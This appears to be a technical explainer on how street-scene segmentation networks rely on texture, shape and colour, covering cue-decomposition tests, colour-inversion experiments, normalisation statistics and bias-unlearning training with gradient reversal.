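The fullest evidence on trained street-scene networks comes from Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*. They tested 22 downloaded networks, all trained on Cityscapes, on two altered copies of the validation images, one with the texture smoothed away and one with the layout destroyed.

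EED does the smoothing. It treats the image as a surface on which brightness spreads like heat:

∂u/∂t = ∇ᵀ( g(∇u_σ ∇u_σᵀ) ∇u ),  with u(x, 0) = f(x)

Here f is the original image, u the image as it changes, and t the amount of smoothing so far. ∇u is the gradient, which points in the direction in which brightness rises fastest, and u_σ is a slightly blurred copy of u that the filter uses to locate edges. Without g, the equation would spread brightness equally in all directions and blur everything. With g, the speed depends on the direction. Along an edge it is always 1. Across an edge it is

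g(s) = 1 / √(1 + s/κ²)

where s is the squared steepness of the blurred copy and κ sets how much contrast counts as an edge. Heinert and colleagues used κ = 1/15.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1. At a strong edge, where it changes by 0.5 from one pixel to the next, s is 0.25 and the speed across the edge is 0.13. On a faintly mottled wall, where the change is 0.02, the speed is 0.96, so the wall's pattern evens out while the edge stays sharp. Fine high-contrast patterns can also disappear, because stripes a pixel or two wide largely cancel out in the blurred copy and the filter detects no edge there. After 5,792 small steps, a street looks roughly like a painting in flat patches of colour.

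To destroy the layout, Heinert and colleagues used Voronoi shuffling. They picked N random points in the image and assigned every pixel to the nearest one, so that the cell of point p is

V(p) = { x : ‖x − p‖ ≤ ‖x − q‖ for every other point q }

They then filled each cell with a piece of the same photograph, taken from a random place and cut to the cell's shape. The labels moved with the pixels, so every pixel was still labelled correctly. For example, a piece of pavement moved into the sky would still be labelled "sidewalk".

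(These cells differ from the ones that Mütze and colleagues used for training, which held a single class each. A shuffled cell can contain a car door, part of a wheel and the road beneath.)

With the usual 32 cells, shuffling removes less shape than intended. A Cityscapes image measures 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so the average cell has the area of a 256 by 256 square, large enough to hold a distant pedestrian or a whole traffic light. In one of the paper's examples, a network recognised traffic lights and signs inside the cells. In the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) remarks that removing shape while keeping texture is much harder than removing texture while keeping shape. Kim and colleagues found the same problem with cue-conflict images.

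### Scoring the finished networks

Let Q_S be a network's mIoU on the smoothed images, where shape remains, and Q_T its mIoU on the shuffled images, where texture remains. Heinert and colleagues divide each by its average over all the networks tested, s and t, and define the shape-bias score as

S = (Q_S/s) / (Q_S/s + Q_T/t)

The averages over the 22 Cityscapes networks are s = 25.97% and t = 36.43%. DeepLabV3+, a successor to DeepLabV3, with a 101-layer ResNet encoder, scored 17.9% on smoothed images and 34.6% on shuffled ones. Dividing gives 0.689 and 0.950, so

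S = 0.689 / (0.689 + 0.950) = 0.42

SegFormer-B4 scored 39.2% and 40.0%, which gives S = 0.58.

The averages put the two tests on a common scale, but they also make the score relative. A score of 0.5 means that a network's balance between the tests is typical of this collection, and every network's score would have dropped if Heinert and colleagues had included more transformers. The raw numbers are easier to interpret as a measure of reliance. On ordinary images, DeepLabV3+ reaches 80.2% and SegFormer-B4 reaches 81.9%. DeepLabV3+ keeps 22% of its original score after smoothing and 43% after shuffling, while SegFormer-B4 keeps 48% and 49%.

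Smoothed images contain enough information for a network to score well above the 17.9% that DeepLabV3+ got on them after ordinary training. Mütze and colleagues trained a small DeepLabV3 from scratch on smoothed colour images, and it reached 48.5% on such images, even though they had run the filter for longer and used a much smaller encoder. Ordinary training had therefore not taught DeepLabV3+ to use information worth at least 30 points.

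Part of that gap comes from unfamiliarity. No real camera produces flat patches of colour, and the strange look may hurt a network's performance as much as the missing texture does. The two effects are hard to separate in any test that alters images, including tests with shuffled images. The distinction may not matter much for a car driving in its first snowfall, because snow is unfamiliar as well.

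A score made from a ratio can also shift towards shape because a network does badly on the shuffled images. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation* (Stillger, Hamscher and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. It applied the same score, with 128 cells, to near-infrared images of streets in Seoul. DeepLabV3+ scored 0.37 when trained on real near-infrared images and 0.43, which indicates more reliance on shape, when trained on colour images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. However, the game-trained network's mIoU on the real, unaltered street images was 21.6%, against 67.0% for the other. Stillger and colleagues trace its higher score to game textures that don't carry over to infrared. Kim and colleagues made the same complaint about the cue-conflict score. Reporting the two accuracies as well as their ratio would remedy the problem in both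 cases.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Among the 22 Cityscapes networks, all eight transformers score higher (0.51 to 0.65) than the nine convolutional networks (0.37 to 0.49) and the five that add attention or context modules to a convolutional encoder (0.35 to 0.46). Greater accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since the smallest SegFormer is 3.7 points less accurate than DeepLabV3+ on ordinary images but 13.0 points more accurate on smoothed ones.

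Mask2Former allows a closer comparison because the same segmentation design can use either kind of encoder. On smoothed images, it reached 21.1% with a convolutional ResNet-101 and 39.7% with Swin-B, a transformer. However, the Swin encoder was pretrained on the larger, 22,000-class version of ImageNet, so its advantage could be due to the data as well as the architecture.

When Mütze and colleagues trained the networks without pretraining, the difference shrank to one of degree. The cues ranked almost the same for SegFormer as for DeepLabV3, and the two did about equally well on full images. SegFormer scored higher on nearly every partial cue, by 8 points for smoothed colour images and 12 for texture with colour. But its advantage may come from coping better with the mismatch between training and test images. The edge-map results hint at this, since SegFormer reached 54.8% and DeepLabV3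 55.8% when the test images were edge maps too. Transformers may well tolerate unfamiliar images better without being any better at learning shape.

The separation between convolutional networks and transformers is less clear outside Cityscapes. On ADE20K, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes with 150 classes, Heinert and colleagues found that some convolutional networks scored as high as 0.52 and some transformers as low as 0.44. For the Seoul streets, Stillger and colleagues report 0.37 for DeepLabV3+, 0.43 for SegFormer and 0.54 for Mask2Former with a Swin encoder, all trained on real images. The Seoul values aren't comparable with the Cityscapes ones because the averages s and t come from a different collection, which includes many networks trained on restyled images. Their order is still informative, with DeepLabV3+ again the lowest but SegFormer closer to it than to Mask2Former. Training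 on game images raised the scores of DeepLabV3+ and Mask2Former but lowered SegFormer's from 0.43 to 0.30, so the effect of a change in training data depends on the architecture.

Kayyam makes the strongest claim about architecture. He argues that convolution itself causes texture bias, because small filters favour local statistics and pooling discards the spatial relations that define a shape, and that more data or augmentation won't remove it. He trained networks on images of squares filled with stripes and circles filled with dots, so that either cue was enough to learn the task. When he swapped the textures, the networks relied on texture. However, so did a transformer and a plain network without any convolution, which counts against his explanation. The images were also only 28 pixels across, and he trained without augmentation, which Burgert and colleagues, among others, have found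 to matter a good deal.

There is also evidence that the cues a transformer uses depend on how it was trained. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) used small classifiers, or probes, to read the division between object and background from transformers' internal features. Replacing every region's surface with a random texture or colour hardly reduced the probes' performance for most models. Performance fell substantially more for most of the models trained for object recognition, but was still better than a guess based on position. The images weren't street scenes, but the result suggests that knowing a network is a transformer isn't enough to predict which cues it will use.

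### Does less reliance on texture mean more robustness?

Engineers care about reliance on texture mainly because it might predict failure. Heinert and colleagues tested this by corrupting the images in five ways: lowering the contrast, blurring, adding noise, scrambling the phase of the image's wave components, and filtering out everything except fine detail. Averaged over the corruptions, DeepLabV3+ kept 43% of its original score and SegFormer-B4 kept 56%.

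They then ranked the networks by robustness and checked which simpler measures produced a similar ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The table compares the Cityscapes networks with 43 networks that classify ImageNet photographs.

| Measure | Cityscapes segmentation | ImageNet classification |
|---|---|---|
| shape-bias score, 32 cells | 0.67 | 0.71 |
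| shape-bias score, 128 cells | 0.81 | – |
| accuracy on smoothed images | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| accuracy on shuffled images, 32 cells | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| average share kept on smoothed and shuffled images | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| accuracy on ordinary images | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The average of the two altered tests, which rises when a network can use either cue, is the best predictor of robustness in classification but the worst in the table for segmentation. Heinert and colleagues conclude that a segmentation network's robustness depends heavily on its ability to use shape and little on its ability to use texture. Their shuffling results fit this. With 128 cells, which leave fewer objects intact, accuracy on shuffled images hardly predicts robustness (0.20), so including it in the average only adds noise. The difference between classification and segmentation may come from the task. A classifier needs one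 correct answer per image and can get it from any surviving patch of texture, such as fur, but a segmentation network has to find the border of every object.

The figure of 0.81 deserves some caution because it is the best result from three cell counts. A finer shuffle did not help on ADE20K, where the score's correlation was 0.75 with 16 cells and 0.40 with 64. Plain accuracy on smoothed images had a correlation of 0.85 on the same dataset, which makes it the steadier and simpler predictor.

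More seriously, the correlation largely reflects the gap between architectures. Transformers are both more accurate on smoothed images and more robust than convolutional networks, so pooling the two groups almost guarantees a strong correlation. Calculated from the published scores, the rank correlation between accuracy on smoothed images and robustness on Cityscapes is about 0.45 among the nine convolutional networks and 0.33 among the eight transformers. With so few networks, either figure could be due to chance. The data are consistent with the idea that relying less on texture makes a given network more robust, but they don't establish it. That requires training one architecture to rely less on texture and measuring whether it becomes more robust. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports such an attempt with restyled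 training images.

Networks that are more accurate on smoothed images also tend to be more robust to blur (correlation 0.90) and low contrast (0.86), but not to the filter that leaves only fine detail (−0.13). That filter removes the large, smooth regions that these networks use well. Under it, DeepLabV3+ kept 34% of its score, while SETR, a transformer with one of the highest shape-bias scores, kept about 16%.

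### Neither test removes colour

EED keeps the colours of large regions, and shuffling moves colours around without changing them. A network that identified vegetation only by its green colour could therefore do well on both sets of images. The shape-bias score doesn't measure reliance on colour, so a network with a high score may still fail to recognise a tree in autumn.

The infrared study comes closer to testing this, because an infrared camera records no visible hue and renders surfaces at different brightness. Stillger and colleagues found that Mask2Former's mIoU was only 2.3 points higher on colour photographs from Seoul than on the near-infrared images, while DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer showed notably larger gaps. They took this to suggest that Mask2Former relies comparatively little on spectral information. But materials reflect infrared differently from visible light, so texture changes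 along with colour, and the gap can't be attributed to colour alone.

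## What happens when only the colours of the validation images change?

The direct way to measure reliance on colour is to recolour the validation images, keep the labels, and see how far the score falls. Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Just Drive*, did this with DeepLabV3 networks trained on Cityscapes, using greyscale, random colour jitter and inversion. Their baseline, trained in the ordinary way, lost between a third and nearly all of its score.

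### Three manipulations and three pixels

Greyscale conversion replaces a pixel's red, green and blue values with one weighted sum,

Y = 0.299·R + 0.587·G + 0.114·B

and copies Y into all three channels so that the image still fits the network's input.

Colour jitter draws random factors for each image. For a value x in any channel, the usual steps are

brightness: x′ = a·x
contrast: x′ = b·x + (1 − b)·m
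saturation: x′ = s·x + (1 − s)·Y

where m is the mean grey value of the whole image and Y the grey value of the pixel. A fourth step turns the hue by some angle around the colour circle. Results outside the range 0 to 255 are clipped. Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei don't report how strong their jitter was, which makes its score hard to compare with anyone else's.

Inversion subtracts each channel from the maximum:

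x′ = 255 − x

The table shows all three applied to a dark green leaf, a grey road and a bright sky. The jitter row shows a single draw, with brightness multiplied by 1.2 and hue rotated by a tenth of the colour circle. *Continual BatchNorm Adaptation (CBNA) for Semantic Segmentation* (Klingner, Ayache and Fingscheidt, 2022) used these values as upper limits when training street-scene networks.

| | Leaf | Road | Sky |
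|---|---|---|---|
| original | (40, 70, 30) | (110, 110, 110) | (200, 220, 245) |
| greyscale | 56 | 110 | 217 |
| jitter, one draw | (36, 84, 53) | (132, 132, 132) | (240, 246, 255) |
| inverted | (215, 185, 225) | (145, 145, 145) | (55, 35, 10) |

Greyscale keeps the order from dark to light and leaves the road unchanged, but it loses information because different colours can share a grey value. A dark red coat at (110, 30, 50) also comes out at 56, so it would blend into a hedge. This draw of the jitter also keeps the order, and the leaf is still green but bluer. The sky is now almost white because clipping has removed most of its blue.

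Inverting an image's colours loses no information, since inverting them again restores the original. But it changes every hue to its opposite and swaps light and dark. The leaf becomes pale purple and the sky very dark brown.

Inversion reverses the direction of the difference between two pixel values but preserves its size. The leaf and the road, for example, differ by 40 in the green channel both before and after. Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei expected inversion to do the most damage because they thought it corrupts the relationships between pixel values the most, which isn't quite right for the size of the differences. But filters are also sensitive to direction. The weights of a typical edge filter sum to zero, so a response of +80 on the original image becomes −80 on the inverted one, and the next step in most convolutional networks sets negative responses to zero. A filter that detects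 bright sky above dark trees therefore gives no response to the same treetops in an inverted image.

### From 58.5% to 8.5%

The table shows the baseline's IoU in per cent, first averaged over the classes and then for each category.

| | Original | Greyscale | Jitter | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU over classes | 58.5 | 36.2 | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| flat | 93.6 | 88.7 | 80.3 | 32.8 |
| construction | 85.0 | 61.9 | 56.6 | 20.5 |
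| object | 47.7 | 31.1 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| nature | 87.6 | 54.8 | 68.7 | 3.6 |
| sky | 86.8 | 78.7 | 65.1 | 0.3 |
| human | 66.5 | 29.8 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
| vehicle | 86.3 | 49.5 | 38.6 | 17.0 |
| mean over categories | 79.1 | 56.4 | 50.8 | 14.0 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of 85.5%, is the relative change under inversion:

(58.5 − 8.5) / 58.5 = 50.0 / 58.5 = 85.5%

In the same terms, greyscale costs 22.3 points or 38%, and jitter 25.2 points or 43%.

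The score on inverted images is lower than a network could get by ignoring the image. The position-only baseline from Cordts and colleagues reached 10.1% over classes and 26.3% over categories, against 8.5% and 14.0% here. The comparison is rough, because theirs used the test set and 19 classes, while *Just Drive* counts 20. Giving all 20 classes equal probability at every pixel would also produce a lower loss, ln 20 or about 3.0, than the baseline network's 3.11 on inverted images. So the altered colours lead the network to wrong answers as well as depriving it of evidence.

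### Do the three pixels explain the categories?

Inversion changes the leaf's grey value from 56 to 199 and the sky's from 217 to 38, so the two roughly swap. The road's grey value changes only from 110 to 145. If the network classified surfaces by their brightness and hue, scores should fall most for sky and nature and least for flat, and they did. Flat kept 35% of its original score, nature 4% and sky less than 1%. The other four categories, which have no typical colour, kept between 20% and 24%.

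The example explains the order of the losses better than their size. Flat still fell by 61 points, a lot for a surface whose colour hardly changed. This may be partly because much asphalt is darker than the example, and a value of 70 would become 185. Flat also loses points whenever the network labels something else as road. To separate these effects, one would have to count how often the network mistook each class for another, which Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei list as future work.

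The greyscale column helps separate the effect of hue from that of brightness. Sky lost only 8 points without its blue, so the network must recognise it mainly from other evidence, such as its brightness and position. Nature lost 33 points, which suggests that green matters for recognising it.

Humans and vehicles lost even more, about 37 points each. Clothes and cars come in every colour, so a typical pixel colour can't explain the loss, but false positives might. People and riders together make up about 1.3% of the pixels in the Cityscapes training images, by Chu and colleagues' count. If a network found all of those pixels but also gave the label to another 2% of the image, its IoU for humans would be 1.3 / 3.3, or 39%. In some of the example images in *Just Drive*, the baseline makes this kind of error, labelling patches of a building as pedestrians, though those images have artificial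 rain or fog and not altered colours.

### Brightness does much of the damage

Inversion changes hue and brightness together, so the 85.5% doesn't measure reliance on hue alone. Rotating only the leaf's hue by 180 degrees gives (60, 30, 70), a dark purple with a grey value of 44, whereas inversion gives a pale purple with a grey value of 199.

Reversing brightness alone can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers on German traffic signs and tested them on negatives. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 12.7%. When they trained and tested again in greyscale, where there is no hue to alter, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 12.3%. Ten people who sorted the same kinds of image lost between one and two percentage points, so the signs were still recognisable in the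 negatives.

Tests that alter hue and leave brightness mostly alone find smaller losses. *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) is mainly about event cameras, sensors that record only changes in brightness, but it also compares nine ResNet-34 classifiers on ImageNet photographs with the hue rotated in steps of 36°. The ordinarily trained network scored 73.9% on unaltered photographs. Its scores on the nine rotated versions average 60.5%, slightly below the 62.4% it scored in greyscale.

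Learning to favour shape over texture evidently isn't enough to make a network ignore colour. Four of the nine networks had much higher shape-bias scores on the cue-conflict test than the baseline's 0.21, but only two of them did clearly better than the baseline when hues changed. Those two had learned from the predictions of a network trained on event-camera recordings. The more accurate of them scored 0.38 for shape bias and averaged 65.4% over all hue angles, including the unaltered one, against 61.8% for the baseline. A network trained on both repainted and ordinary photographs had a higher shape bias, 0.43, but averaged only 62.3%. The network with the highest shape bias, 0.57, was trained on images with tiny perturbations designed to cause errors, and it had the largest drop under hue rotation.

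How much hue matters also depends on the classes. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) had three ImageNet classifiers sort photographs into 16 broad categories such as car and dog. Greyscale and opponent colours were minor distortions, and the networks did about as well on them as people did. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) reports that greyscale lowered performance by an average of 4.81% for three networks and 1.88% for people.

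Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, found that accuracy fell far more with finer categories. They tested networks on greyscale images and on images with swapped channels, where the green values go in the red channel, the blue in the green and the red in the blue. The swap turns a green leaf dark red and leaves a grey road unchanged. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on 102 kinds of flower scored 92.0% on ordinary images, 16.9% in greyscale and 9.7% after the swap. On STL-10, which has photographs in ten everyday categories, the scores were 70.3%, 64.1% and 52.5%. Networks that started from ImageNet weights relied less on colour, and the greyscale score on flowers rose to 64.8%.

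The driving network doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because it had broad categories and a pretrained encoder but still lost 38% of its score in greyscale. The reason may be that segmentation requires labelling the whole scene, and so much of a street scene is surface. There is little evidence on how hue alone affects segmentation. *CAM-Seg* (2025), which presents a different kind of segmentation network, reports that hue shifts made the network confuse objects of similar colour. It also reports that removing all saturation reduced quality significantly, while doubling the saturation made little difference.

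### Out-of-date statistics inside the network

Some of the fall may have nothing to do with colour as a cue. Most convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature map before passing it on:

f̂ = γ · (f − μ) / σ + β

Here f is a filter's response, and γ and β are learned constants. As Klingner and colleagues explain, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that response, which the network tracks during training and then keeps fixed. Suppose a filter averaged 50 in training, with a standard deviation of 20. If recoloured images raise the average to 110, the rescaled responses centre on 3 instead of 0, and the next layer gets inputs unlike any it was trained on. This affects every later layer, even if the filter had nothing to do with colour.

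Inversion is the image change most likely to cause such a shift. Singh and colleagues compared the distribution of pixel values before and after each change, using a measure that is 0 when the two are identical. Across six datasets, the measure was 0.04 to 0.10 for greyscale, 0.07 to 0.15 for the channel swap and 0.27 to 0.34 for inversion.

One way to check is to recompute μ and σ on the altered images, without any labels, and test again. Burns and Steinhardt (2021) did this for a ResNet-50 in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*. Accuracy rose from 38.1% to 46.9% on photographs with noise, blur and similar corruptions, and from 7.1% to 10.2% on repainted ones. To explain why this helps, they imagine a network that treats green as evidence for a frog. If every image becomes greener, a slightly green image should no longer count as evidence for a frog, and subtracting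 the new, higher average has that effect.

They also show a limit of recomputing. It exactly undoes a change of the form f′ = a·f + b when a and b are the same for every image and position. A brightness factor in colour jitter is close to such a change, at least in the first layer. Converting to greyscale isn't, because it alters the leaf but not the road.

Inversion does have the right form, but with a = −1. A first-layer response r becomes c − r, where c is a constant that depends on the filter's weights. The new mean is c − μ and the standard deviation is still σ, so the rescaled response is

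((c − r) − (c − μ)) / σ = −(r − μ) / σ

Recomputing the statistics would remove the shift, but every response would still have the wrong sign, so the main damage from inversion would remain.

On street scenes the results of recomputing are mixed. Klingner and colleagues blended the stored statistics with those of the current test image:

μ_new = (1 − η) · μ_stored + η · μ_image

They did the same for the variance. For a network trained on images from *Grand Theft Auto V* and tested on real streets, a moderate η added about 3 to 5 points of mIoU. Larger values reduced the gain, probably because statistics from a single image are unstable.

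*TTN* (2023) used DeepLabV3+ trained on Cityscapes, which is closer to the network in *Just Drive*. Replacing the stored statistics with those of two test images at a time made it do worse on other street datasets. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *From Question to Exploration*, saw the same with the largest SegFormer on images of fog, night, rain and snow, where the average fell from 61.0% to 57.7%. (SegFormer's encoder uses another kind of normalisation, so that result has less bearing on convolutional networks.)

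None of these studies recomputed the statistics on greyscale or inverted street images, so it isn't known exactly how much of the baseline's fall the statistics explain. Judging by the gains elsewhere, they more likely explain a few of the 22 points lost in greyscale than most of them. Normalisation layers also don't seem to be what makes networks fragile. In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2018), a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, scored 38.7% on negatives with batch normalisation and 21.4% without.

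### Used but not needed

Networks seem to rely on hue in street scenes, but they also seem able to learn to do almost as well without it. The baseline in *Just Drive* lost 22.3 points on greyscale images, while the network that Mütze and colleagues trained on greyscale from the start scored only one point below its colour counterpart. The two studies differ in their encoders, pretraining and class counts, but these differences can hardly account for a gap of this size.

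A network can also learn to do without the direction of brightness. When Hosseini and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on negatives as well as ordinary photographs, it scored 78.5% on negatives and 78.3% on ordinary ones, 1.4 points less than before. When they left one class's negatives out of training, the network still recognised 75.8% of them, so it had learned something more general than what each inverted object looks like.

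Retraining can improve a network's scores without ending its reliance on a cue. Singh and colleagues trained a pretrained network on bird photographs with randomly swapped channels, and then on ordinary ones. Its accuracy after a channel swap was 69.9%, up from 17.6%, but its accuracy in greyscale was only 45.4%, so it still depended on some colour being present. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell, from 77.4% to 71.5%, as one might expect if colour helps to tell 200 species apart.

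Whether a network comes to rely on a cue it doesn't need depends partly on its training images. Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei found a much smaller gap in loss between original and recoloured validation images in networks trained on SYNTHIA than in those trained on Cityscapes, and they suggest that SYNTHIA's wide range of lighting is responsible. Hosseini and colleagues' 2017 results fit this idea. Their best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 47.9% on negatives, but it still did far better than the traffic-sign networks. They attribute this to the variety of colours within each CIFAR-10 class. But the SYNTHIA comparison uses only loss, and the two datasets have different images and labels. SYNTHIA's rendered streets also have few and distinctive textures, and a network that relied on those would be less affected by a change of colour even if it had learned nothing from the lighting.

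## How does bias-unlearning training work?

Different training might stop a network from relying on colour it doesn't need. The ordinary loss doesn't penalise this reliance, so bias-unlearning training adds a second output head that predicts the image's colours from the network's internal features, and changes those features so that the prediction fails. The version used on street scenes comes from *Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018), which developed it for image classification. This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who criticised the cue-conflict score.

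("Unlearning" has a second meaning in machine learning, which is removing the influence of particular training examples from a finished network. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training*, use some of the same machinery for that purpose. Here the thing to remove is an attribute, colour, and the removal happens during training.)

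### Two heads on one set of features

The method splits a network into a feature extractor f, which turns an image x into features f(x), and a task head g, which turns those features into class predictions. It then adds a bias head h, a small network that predicts the unwanted attribute b(x) from the same features. After training, the developer discards h, so the finished network is no larger or slower than the original.

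The developer must know in advance which attribute to remove and have a label for it on every training image. For colour, the labels can be computed from the image itself. Kim and colleagues subsampled each image by a factor of 4 and divided each channel's range of values, 0 to 255, into eight even levels. If the levels are numbered from 0 to 7, the dark green leaf of the earlier example, (40, 70, 30), becomes (1, 2, 0), the grey road, (110, 110, 110), becomes (3, 3, 3), and the bright sky, (200, 220, 245), becomes (6, 6, 7).

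These labels describe brightness as well as hue. To predict the road's label, h needs the information that the road is medium grey, and training then pushes f to remove that information too. This is useful if the aim is to handle inverted images, where much of the damage comes from the change in brightness. But brightness differences also produce the edges that a network needs to recognise shapes. The coarse grid and the eight levels leave out some fine detail, so training puts less pressure on f to remove it.

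### From information to a loss function

To penalise colour in the features, one needs a measure of how much colour they contain. Kim and colleagues use mutual information, which builds on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a colour B with possible values b, the entropy is

H(B) = −Σ_b P(b) · ln P(b)

If B is one of eight equally common levels, H(B) is ln 8, or 2.08. The conditional entropy H(B | F) is the average uncertainty left once the features F are known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

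I(B; F) = H(B) − H(B | F)

If the features narrow the colour down to two equally likely levels, the remaining uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.69, so the features carry 1.39 units of information about colour. This amount can range from zero, when the features don't help predict the level, to 2.08, when they determine it exactly.

The training objective adds this quantity to the usual loss:

min over f, g:  E[ L_c(y, g(f(x))) ] + λ · I(b(X); f(X))

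E is the average over training images, and L_c is the cross-entropy loss, −ln p for the correct label y. λ sets the weight of the penalty on colour information. Kim and colleagues penalise the features rather than the class predictions because g receives only the features, so its predictions cannot carry more information about colour than the features do. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) relies on a related bound. When an extra head on the encoder identifies the bias almost perfectly, the information about the bias in that head's predictions is an upper limit on the information about it in the class predictions.

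H(B) depends only on the training images, so no change to f can alter it. Minimising the mutual information is therefore the same as minimising

−H(B | F) = E_x E_{b∼P(·|f(x))} [ ln P(b | f(x)) ]

where P(b | f(x)) is the true probability of each colour given the features. Nobody can calculate this probability directly, and it changes whenever f changes. Kim and colleagues put a stand-in distribution Q in its place, on the condition that Q equals P. The condition is hard to meet, especially early in training, so they turn it into a penalty:

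L_MI = E_x E_{b∼Q} [ ln Q(b | f(x)) ] + μ · D_KL(P ‖ Q)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when Q matches P and grows as they move apart. The number μ weights the penalty.

The bias head now comes in as Q. It can approximate P without anyone knowing P, simply by learning to predict colours from examples. Its loss is the ordinary cross-entropy,

L_B = E_x[ L_c(b(x), h(f(x))) ] = H(B | F) + D_KL(P ‖ Q)

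with the divergence averaged over the images. The first term on the right doesn't depend on h, so when h gets better at predicting colour, Q necessarily moves towards P.

Putting the pieces together gives the final form:

min over f, g; max over h:  E_x[ L_c(y, g(f(x))) + λ · E_{b∼Q}[ ln Q(b | f(x)) ] ] − μ · L_B

Training changes g to lower the task loss and h to lower the colour loss L_B, since maximising −L_B is the same as minimising L_B. It simultaneously changes f to lower the task loss, flatten h's predictions towards equal probabilities (the λ term), and raise the colour loss (the μ term). Kim and colleagues keep h fixed when they apply the λ term, because the maximisation would otherwise push h towards overconfident predictions.

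The last step isn't a strict derivation. The divergence penalty was meant to keep Q close to P, whereas the final formula also trains f against h. Kim and colleagues justify this by the intuition that features that make colour hard to predict should contain less of it. By the identity above, this is true if h predicts as well as the features allow, because the divergence is then zero and L_B equals H(B | F), so raising L_B removes information about colour. If h lags behind, f can raise L_B merely by changing faster than h can adapt.

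### One training iteration

Kim and colleagues' description amounts to the following steps:

1. Take a batch of images with their class labels, and compute colour labels from the images.
2. Run the images through f, and pass the features to both g and h.
3. Compute the task loss from g's predictions and add the λ term, which is lowest when h gives every colour the same probability.
4. With h fixed, adjust f and g slightly to lower this sum.
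5. Pass the features to h again, this time through a gradient reversal layer, and compute the colour loss L_B.
6. Adjust h to lower L_B. On the way back to f, the reversal layer multiplies the gradient by −μ, so the same pass adjusts f to raise L_B.

According to Kim and colleagues, f and g first learn quickly to classify using the bias. Then h learns to predict the bias, and the features begin to lose it only after that.

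### Gradient reversal with numbers

The reversal layer predates bias unlearning. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced it in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) to adapt a classifier from one kind of image (the source domain) to another (the target domain) for which they had no class labels. Their second head predicts which domain an image comes from. The layer passes the features on unchanged in the forward direction and multiplies the gradient by a negative number in the backward direction, so standard training software can handle both sides of the contest in a single pass. Kim and colleagues cite a later account of the technique, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015).

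With η as the learning rate, the updates are

θ_f ← θ_f − η · ( ∂L_task/∂θ_f − μ · ∂L_B/∂θ_f )
θ_g ← θ_g − η · ∂L_task/∂θ_g
θ_h ← θ_h − η · ∂L_B/∂θ_h

where θ_f, θ_g and θ_h are the weights of the three parts. (Ganin and Lempitsky write λ for the strength of the reversal and μ for the learning rate. The symbols here follow Kim and colleagues where they can.) Only the minus sign before μ differs from ordinary training with two heads.

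Take one patch of a green tree, and let f compute two features from it: w₁ times a colour signal and w₂ times an outline signal. Both signals and both weights are 1. The task head adds the two features, which gives a score of 2 and a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88.1%, for "vegetation". The bias head doubles the colour feature and ignores the outline. It also has a score of 2, and gives a probability of 88.1% for "green". Both answers are right, and each leaves an error of 0.119, which determines the gradients:

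| | w₁ (colour) | w₂ (outline) |
|---|---|---|
| gradient of the task loss | −0.119 | −0.119 |
| gradient of the colour loss | −0.238 | 0 |
| combined, with reversal (μ = 1) | +0.119 | −0.119 |
| weight after the update (η = 0.1) | 0.988 | 1.012 |

Ordinary training would have raised both weights to 1.012. With the reversal, the weight on colour falls while the weight on outline still rises. Attaching the bias head without the reversal would raise the colour weight to 1.036, and the network would rely on colour more than before.

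When μ is 0.5, the two pulls on the colour weight cancel, so it stays at 1. If μ is smaller, the weight keeps growing, but more slowly.

The bias head changes in the same update. Its weight on the colour feature rises from 2 to 2.012, and its weight on the outline feature rises from 0 to 0.012 because a tree's outline was present when the right answer was "green". In a set of summer photographs, the outline weight would keep growing, since most things shaped like trees are green. The reversal would then start to penalise the outline as well. Unlearning is safest when the attribute is unrelated to the class, but in street scenes the two are partly related.

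Early in training, the second head's predictions are mostly noise, and so is the gradient that the layer reverses. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raised the strength gradually from 0 to 1:

strength = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

where p is the fraction of training completed. It reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 by the halfway point.

In one of their tests, a classifier trained on 100,000 synthetic road signs recognised 74.0% of real German ones. Adding gradient reversal and unlabelled real images to the training raised this to 88.7%, compared with 99.9% for a classifier trained on labelled real signs. The method failed to adapt a classifier from plain handwritten digits to photographed house numbers. Kim and colleagues' setting is harder in one respect, because they have only a description of the bias and no images from the conditions in which the network will be used.

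### Confusing the bias head instead of defeating it

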